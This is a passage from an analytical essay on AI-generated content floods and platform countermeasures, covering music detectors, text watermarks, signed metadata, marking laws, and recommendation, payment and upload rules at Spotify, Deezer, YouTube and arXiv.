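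Completed purchases, like the verified reviews of the blender, cost money to fake. A purchase shows what someone was willing to pay for before using it, so it is a better guide to the appeal of a product's description than to its quality. Purchase data also gives more weight to people who buy a lot, and it doesn't exist for most of what people ask a chatbot.

Raters whom the developer knows personally are easier to train and supervise. *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026) compared ways of finding people to judge whether "they" in a sentence means one person or several. The researchers had to discard the work of 23 of their 41 crowdworkers for inattention and poor quality, which raised the cost of 100 usable examples from about $41 to $93. Local students cost about $69. They were right 81% of the time, compared with 69% for crowdworkers who called themselves experts in English, but the pilot was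 so small that this difference could be chance.

Students at one university are a poor sample of a chatbot's users, and a small group of trusted raters will share some tastes and blind spots, so their errors can be correlated. Knowing who the raters are isn't enough, since employers knew the contractors who lost their jobs for using AI. Supervision probably matters more, but it is expensive and limits how many people can take part.

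Measured outcomes, such as whether a repaired program still works a month later or whether a patient recovered, come closest to what people want from advice. They are hard to fake when an independent party measures them, but they arrive slowly and depend on much besides the advice. They can also mislead if the measure is too narrow. For example, a company that counts a problem as solved when the customer doesn't write again will also count the problems of customers who gave up.

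## Platform countermeasures

Because feedback that is hard to fake is scarce, platforms also try to limit the damage from synthetic content itself. They can detect it, ask its makers to label it, show it to fewer people, pay less for it, or make it harder to submit.

### How detectors work

Many music generators first produce a compressed version of a song and then expand it into sound in several steps. Each step turns one number into several, which leaves a faint, regular pattern. If a step receives 4,000 numbers a second and turns each into eight, its output tends to have small peaks of energy at multiples of 4,000 hertz. Dugelay, Barand and colleagues (2026) explain in *Improved Robustness in AI-Generated Music Detection* that the positions of the peaks depend only on the generator's design, so training the same design on different music doesn't move them.

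An earlier detector by Deezer's researchers looks for these peaks. It averages the energy at each frequency over the whole track, subtracts the smooth background, and passes what remains between 5,000 and 16,000 hertz to a simple classifier. In the researchers' own tests, it was more than 99% accurate.

Speeding up a song by 5% moves a peak from 8,000 to 8,400 hertz, away from where this detector checks for it. Dugelay and colleagues, some of whom work at Deezer, built a detector that handles speed changes by sliding a template along a logarithmic frequency scale and using the best match. This works because a change of speed multiplies every frequency by the same number, which shifts the whole pattern along that scale without changing its shape. The detector stayed nearly perfect at speeds from 0.7 to 1.4 times the original, but they tested it on songs from the generators it was trained on.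 A generator with a different design would have different peaks, or none.

Some AI-text detectors measure how predictable each word is, and others learn from large sets of human and AI examples. Either kind can mistake plain or formulaic writing for AI output. In 2023, Weixin Liang and colleagues ran seven detectors on essays that non-native speakers had written for an English test. On average, the detectors wrongly flagged 61% of the essays. Newer detectors do much better on ordinary English articles, but the free version of Pangram still flagged 28.5% of old web pages that mixed English with another language.

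### Independent tests of music detectors

In *MUSEBENCH*, Liu, Meerza and colleagues (2026) compared 11 detectors on about 361,000 tracks, including AI music from ten generators. They trained their own copy of Deezer's published method, which may differ from the system Deezer now runs. On unedited tracks, their copy's sensitivity and specificity averaged 97.6%, and several other detectors scored above 99%.

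The results were much worse when the AI tracks had gone through ordinary editing, or when the human music came from an unfamiliar source. The table's last column shows how often each detector wrongly flagged music uploaded to the Free Music Archive before 2010.

| Detector | AI tracks missed after loudness change | After MP3 compression | After pitch or speed change | Old human tracks wrongly flagged |
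|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deezer's published method | 5.2% | 12.3% | 93.6% | 5.6% |
| AST | 0.0% | 24.9% | 4.2% | 20.2% |
| ResNet18+Spec | 2.0% | 0.9% | 11.3% | over 40% |
| Ircam Amplify (commercial) | 41.9% | 63.6% | 42.1% | not tested |

AST and ResNet18+Spec learn from pictures of a track's frequencies over time. They usually recognised music from a generator that Liu and colleagues had left out of training, while Deezer's method missed a lot of music from several such generators. However, AST and ResNet18+Spec wrongly flagged far more of the old human music. A detector that labels anything unfamiliar as AI will catch music from new generators but also flag unusual human recordings.

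Each test used a random ten-second excerpt. Longer excerpts gave better results, so a platform that analyses whole songs may make fewer errors than the table suggests.

Liu and colleagues also had a generator remix human songs in response to suggestions from professional musicians. Deezer's method classed 37% of these remixes as human, and ResNet18+Spec classed none as human. Which detector did better depends on whether an AI remix of a human song counts as AI music, which is a matter of definition.

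Training detectors on edited AI tracks helps them recognize AI music after editing, but it could also lead them to treat editing as a sign of AI. *Distinguishing AI-Generated Music from Edited Audio as a Hard-Negative Robustness Task* (2026) describes an approach that includes edited human music among the examples a detector must not flag as AI.

Bob Sturm, who studies AI and music at KTH in Stockholm, doubts that detectors can keep up with generators. He told Knauth (*Kampf gegen KI-Songflut*, 2026) that a generator's fingerprint changes with new versions, so developers have to keep retraining their detectors. Deezer's published method supports his argument. But many spammers may not disguise their songs, and a detector that catches only undisguised songs would still remove a lot of spam.

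### The cost of a wrong flag

Deezer left about 95,000 tracks a day unflagged in April 2026, based on figures from Belfiore (2026), *Deezer : plus de la moitié des titres soumis chaque jour*. If people made all of them, a detector with a false-flag rate of 0.1% would wrongly flag about 95 a day, compared with fewer than 10 at the rate Deezer publishes and about 5,300 at the 5.6% rate Liu and colleagues measured on old recordings. Musicians would probably have noticed thousands of false flags a day, so the false-flag rate of Deezer's current system on new music is probably much lower than 5.6%.

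Deezer applies its AI label to whole albums rather than single tracks, and says this reduces errors further. That depends on how many tracks must be flagged before an album gets the label, which Deezer doesn't state. If the rule requires most tracks to be flagged, one mistake won't mislabel an album. But if one flagged track is enough, a ten-track human album is about ten times as likely as a single song to get a false label.

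A mistake also costs more if the platform deletes a song than if it labels one. Suppose acting against a real AI spam track brings a benefit B, and acting against a human track does harm H. If p is the chance that a flagged track really is AI spam, acting is worthwhile when

p > H / (B + H)

If wrongly labelling a human song does four times as much harm as labelling a spam track does good, the platform should be at least 80% sure before it adds a label. If wrongly deleting a track does 50 times as much harm as correctly deleting one does good, the platform should be at least 98% sure before it deletes.

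Deezer labels AI albums and keeps them out of recommendations based on its detector's results, but it deletes an AI track only if someone has used it for fraud or nobody has played it for six months. The six-month condition offers little protection to a new singer whose song is wrongly flagged, because a song kept out of recommendations may easily go that long without a play. Wrong flags can also do harm beyond Deezer, since Billboard uses the same detector to identify AI tracks in its charts.

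### Watermarks and signed metadata

Developers can make generated content easier to detect by adding a watermark, a hidden pattern that a matching program can find. John Kirchenbauer and colleagues described a simple one for text in 2023. Before choosing each word, the model uses the previous word and a secret key to divide its vocabulary into a green half and a red half, and slightly favours green words. Readers don't notice the difference, but someone with the key can detect the watermark by counting the green words.

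In a 200-word human text, about 100 words will be green by chance. The probability of 140 or more is less than one in ten million. If someone replaces half of the words in a text with 140 green words at random, the count falls to about 110, because a word keeps its bias towards green only if neither it nor the word before it has changed. About one in 11 human texts of that length would have at least that many. Short texts are harder to identify even when nobody has edited them. A 30-word review with the same 70% share of green words would have 21, and about 2% of human reviews of that length would have at least that many.

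The C2PA standard, which many camera makers and AI companies support, uses signed metadata to record who or what made a file and how. A program attaches this record to the file, computes a short code from the file's contents, and signs both the record and the code with a private key. The code no longer matches if someone changes the file, and the signature no longer matches if someone changes the record.

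| What happens to the item | Signed metadata | Watermark |
|---|---|---|
| Someone copies the original file | Survives | Survives |
| A website strips the metadata on upload | Lost | Survives |
| Someone takes a screenshot or records the sound from a speaker | Lost | Often survives |
| Someone copies and pastes text | Lost | Survives |
| Someone rewrites text | Lost | Weakens or disappears |

A valid signature is good evidence of where a file came from, but most human work has no signature, so a missing one is evidence of very little. The same is true of a missing watermark, because anyone who runs an openly available model on their own computer can switch the watermark off, and each watermark needs its own detector.

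Music services mostly rely on uploaders to declare how they used AI. In 2025, Spotify helped develop a standard for this that lets credits show separately whether AI produced the vocals, the instruments or the post-production. Separate credits fit listeners' views better than a single AI label does. In Wendel's report on the 2026 Deezer survey, 54% of people found it unacceptable for a favourite artist to create a whole track with little human involvement, while 45% accepted the use of AI to produce, mix or master a track.

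Spotify promised not to rank songs lower for carrying credits that disclose AI use, and in 2026 it reported receiving tens of thousands of these credits a day. The promise matters because people stop disclosing AI use when doing so counts against them, as curl found when it asked bug reporters whether they had used AI, but it gives fraudsters no reason to be honest.

### Marking laws

Article 50 of the EU AI Act requires providers of generative AI systems to make their text, images, video and audio machine-readable and detectable as AI output, with an exception for tools that merely assist with standard editing. The duty was due to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed giving systems already on the market until February 2027, but in May 2026 negotiators for the Parliament and the member states agreed on 2 December 2026 instead. On that timetable the duty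 has only just begun for most existing systems, so its effect on platforms isn't yet visible.

The marking duty falls on the companies that provide the generators. It doesn't oblige a streaming service to look for the marks or show them to listeners. China's labelling rules, in force since September 2025, also require platforms to check uploaded files for such marks. California requires large AI providers to put hidden disclosures in images, video and sound, but not in text.

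A determined spammer can remove a mark or choose a generator that doesn't add one. Marking laws may therefore be more useful for identifying AI content whose makers aren't trying to hide it. For example, a roofing contractor who has a chatbot write a web page has no reason to remove the watermark. An AI developer that detected the watermark could decide whether to train on the page, but would need access to many AI companies' detection tools. Marking laws also wouldn't add watermarks to text already on the web.

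### Keeping AI content out of recommendations

A platform can leave an item online but stop recommending it. This reduces what a spammer earns from real listeners. Wrongly excluding an item from recommendations also does less harm than wrongly deleting it, although for a new artist the harm may be almost as great.

Deezer credits its rule against recommending AI tracks with keeping them to 1 to 3% of plays. It may be right, but it has published no comparison with listeners who are still recommended AI tracks. The share grew from about 0.5% in September 2025 while the rule was in force. AI uploads tripled over roughly the same period, and the share might have grown faster without the rule. Deezer could test this by lifting the rule for a random sample of listeners, but some of them may not want AI music recommended.

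In August 2026, Spotify announced an "AI Persona" badge for artist profiles that present an AI-generated identity as if it were a real person. The badge grew out of a dispute over the Velvet Sundown, a fake band that gained a large audience in 2025 with AI-generated photos of its members (Fortune, 2026). Spotify says it leaves these artists out of recommendations by default, with exceptions such as when a listener already follows some of them. Artists can declare that they are AI personas. Spotify's reviewers also look for them and notify the artist, who can appeal.

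The badge depends on an artist's public identity, not on how the music was made. A real person can upload wholly AI-generated songs under their own name without getting one. Xania Monet, an artificial singer whose lyrics come from the poet Telisha Jones, seems to qualify for the badge. Spotify is starting with artists above a certain audience size and looks for photorealistic images, so the badge would probably miss thousands of invented artists with abstract cover art and few listeners, like those Michael Smith used.

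Since November 2025, TikTok has let users ask for more or less AI-generated content in their feeds. The Next Web's *Nearly 60% of TikTok videos shown to new users are AI slop* takes Kapwing's 59% figure, from May 2026, as a sign that the control has had little effect. But Kapwing recorded what a new account sees and published no comparable figure from before the control existed, so its test can't show whether the control works for people who use it.

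A control that users must find and switch on does little to discourage spammers. If a tenth of users blocked all AI videos, the people making them would lose roughly a tenth of their audience. They would lose far more if the platform excluded the videos for everyone.

### What Spotify and YouTube removed

Spotify said in September 2025 that it had removed 75 million "spammy tracks" over the previous twelve months. News reports often describe these as AI-generated songs, but Spotify didn't say that AI made them. It mentioned that AI tools had spread rapidly during that time, and the spam tactics it listed include duplicates and artificially short tracks, which can be made without AI.

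Reporters soon changed the description. eWeek's headline, *Spotify Removes 75M AI Spam Tracks in Major Crackdown* (2025), added "AI". The following July, TechSpot's *Spotify is deleting millions of AI-generated music tracks to fend off spammers* (2026) reported that Spotify had removed 75 million AI-generated tracks in 2025 alone.

Spotify gave the figure again on 20 October 2026. Stereogum's *Spotify Rolls Out AI Persona Badges* (2026) quotes it as over 75 million "spammy tracks", while *Spotify Removes 75 Million Songs Identified as ‘AI-Generated Slop or Spam’* (Paul, 2026) again ties it to AI. The period the figure covers is also unclear. Knauth places the removals in 2026, but EconoTimes' *Spotify Excludes More Than 50 Million Tracks From Recommendations* (2026) notes that Spotify didn't specify a period. The company may have removed another 75 million tracks or repeated the figure from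 2025.

The figure of 75 million deleted tracks is also hard to interpret. TechSpot reports that bots upload around 100,000 songs a day to Spotify. That is about 37 million a year, or half of 75 million. Either Spotify also deleted many older tracks, or one of the figures is wrong.

In October Spotify also reported removing more than 50 million "slop and spam" tracks from recommendations. *Spotify is dancing around its AI 'slop and spam' problem* (Holt, 2026) points out that the company has not necessarily deleted them. Knauth notes that Spotify doesn't explain what it counts as spam, so outsiders can't tell how much of either total is AI music, fraud, or dull but legitimate recordings.

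Spotify says it finds these tracks by combining listeners' behaviour, upload patterns, track information and several outside AI detectors. Combining signals can make a weak detector useful. Suppose 10% of uploads are spam, a detector flags spam eight times as often as other music, and spam is ten times as likely as other music to arrive in a mass upload. If the two signals are independent, a track with both has 80 to 9 odds of being spam, or about a 90% chance. But the signals aren't independent for an honest musician who releases a lot of AI-assisted songs, and that musician could trigger both.

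YouTube's rule against "inauthentic content" covers mass-produced and repetitive videos, whether or not AI made them. The Next Web reports that the company closed 16 channels under this rule in January 2026. Together they had 35 million subscribers and nearly 5 billion views. Kapwing had counted 278 AI slop channels with over 63 billion views, so the closures removed at most about 8% of those views.

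The closures also drew complaints that YouTube was penalizing legitimate creators who don't show their faces. A history video narrated over stock pictures may look mass-produced to a reviewer or a program, even if it took days of research. Outsiders can't judge how often this happens unless YouTube publishes the results of appeals.

### Paying less for AI content

Some companies have gone further than Deezer. According to Paste's *Over half of new Deezer uploads are AI-generated* (2026), the streaming service Tidal no longer pays for AI songs, and the music shop Bandcamp has banned them. Both rules remove the reward for uploading thousands of AI tracks in the hope that each gets a few plays. They also take income from people whose listeners knowingly chose their AI music, and give uploaders more reason to hide that a track is AI-generated.

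Penalties for fake plays target the fraud itself. Since 2024, Spotify has charged labels and distributors a fee for tracks with flagrant artificial streaming. The fee makes fraud expensive when it is detected and gives distributors a reason to check their customers. But anyone can buy bot plays for someone else's song, so penalties need an appeal process that can clear innocent parties.

### Entry limits and identity checks

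Platforms can also limit how much each person submits. arXiv is a website where researchers post papers before journals have reviewed them. It received 40,363 papers in September 2026, according to its *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (2026). From 1 October, arXiv limited each submitter to two papers a month. Submissions still rose to 42,152 in October, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026).

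That is an increase of 4.4%, but October is a day longer than September, and the daily average rose by only about 1%, from 1,345 to 1,360. Some researchers may also have submitted papers early to avoid the cap, which would have raised the September figure. One month of data isn't enough to estimate how many papers arXiv would have received without the cap.

There are good reasons why a cap per person may hardly change the total. If n_i is the number of papers that person i wants to submit, a cap of two gives

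total = the sum over all submitters of min(n_i, 2)

Suppose 30,000 people want to submit one paper each, 3,000 want to submit two and 1,000 want to submit four. Without a cap, arXiv would receive 40,000 papers. With a cap of two per person, it would receive 38,000, or 5% fewer. If AI then helps another 2,000 people write one paper each, the total returns to 40,000.

The cap counts only the person who submits a paper, so co-authors can also split submissions among themselves. Five co-authors could submit ten papers a month. A professor who usually submits for a whole group would have to ask students to do it, which is inconvenient but doesn't reduce the number of papers. The cap does stop one person from submitting 50 papers in a month, which protects moderators from the most extreme cases.

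A limit per account works only if opening more accounts is difficult. arXiv asks many new submitters to find an established author who will endorse them. This makes a second account harder to obtain, but it also makes submitting harder for newcomers without contacts.

Music distributors often charge a flat yearly fee for unlimited uploads. At $25 a year, someone who uploads 10,000 songs pays a quarter of a cent for each. If the distributor asked for a deposit of $1 per song and kept it in cases of fraud, that uploader would risk $10,000, while a singer with 12 songs would risk $12. A deposit per song therefore discourages floods more than a yearly fee that brings in the same money from ordinary musicians.

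Spotify has also introduced a badge for verified human artists. Hundreds of thousands of profiles have one, including more than 99% of the artists listeners search for. Newcomers are less likely to have one. Another Spotify tool lets artists approve releases before they appear on their profiles, which prevents strangers from posting AI songs under a real singer's name. Spotify plans to offer this tool to all artists by the end of 2026, according to *Spotify's war on AI slop has already wiped tens of millions* (McNeal, 2026).

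Identifying a song's uploader doesn't identify its listeners. Michael Smith was a real musician whose fraud depended on thousands of fake listeners. Checking listeners' identities would have made the fraud much harder, but it would also require millions of ordinary subscribers to prove who they are.

### Targeting AI or targeting abuse

The table shows who loses out under three kinds of rule, assuming that the platform applies each one without mistakes.

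| Uploader | Rule against AI-made content | Rule against fake plays | Rule against mass-produced content |
|---|---|---|---|
| A poet who turns her lyrics into a few songs with AI | Loses out | Unaffected | Unaffected |
| A fraudster who plays AI songs with bots | Loses out | Loses out | Loses out if there are many songs |
| A fraudster who plays human recordings with bots | Unaffected | Loses out | Loses out if there are many songs |
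| Someone who uploads 10,000 AI songs without using bots | Loses out | Unaffected | Loses out |
| Someone who cuts rain sounds into thousands of short tracks | Unaffected | Unaffected | Loses out |

The case for rules against fake plays is stronger than the case for a ban on AI music if the goal is to protect royalties. At least two thirds of the fake plays Deezer caught were probably on tracks it had not identified as AI, so even a perfect ban on AI music would leave most of the fraud in place. A ban might make the remaining fraud easier to detect, because fraudsters would have fewer songs to spread their plays across.

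Rules against mass production deal better with crowding, since 10,000 uploads use up attention and trial showings no matter who made them. But platforms must decide what counts as too many or too repetitive, and an honest musician who records ambient music every day could break the rules. Low value is even harder to define. A platform that judges value by play counts relies on the same signal that fraudsters manipulate.

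AI origin still matters for other purposes. About 80% of people in Deezer's 2026 survey wanted labels on AI music, including music made only partly with AI. Fraud detection and upload limits don't show listeners whether AI was used. Developers who want human text or ratings for training also need to know where the data came from, even if the AI version is honest and well written.

### Checking the platforms' claims

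The companies that make these rules have mixed interests. Spotify has agreed licences with Universal Music Group and the publisher Kobalt for a paid tool that lets fans make AI covers and remixes. YouTube and TikTok offer their own AI video tools, and both earn advertising money from videos, including slop. Deezer sells its detector to other companies, so reports of a growing flood of synthetic content help its business. These interests are a reason for outsiders to check the companies' figures, though they don't make the figures false.

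Platforms' countermeasures have had little outside checking so far. The EU's Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to pay for yearly independent audits, but these check whether platforms meet their legal duties and needn't measure how accurately the platforms identify AI content. Liu and colleagues could test only a copy of Deezer's published method, and outside researchers can't examine the tracks Spotify deleted.

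An auditor could learn a lot from the results of appeals and from two random samples, one of tracks a platform had acted against and one of tracks it had left alone. The auditor would also need many recordings of known origin. To be 95% confident that a detector wrongly flags fewer than 1 in 10,000 human songs, the auditor would have to test about 30,000 of them and find no false flags. The 8,672 old recordings in Liu and colleagues' test would have been too few to show this, even if Deezer's method had made no mistakes.
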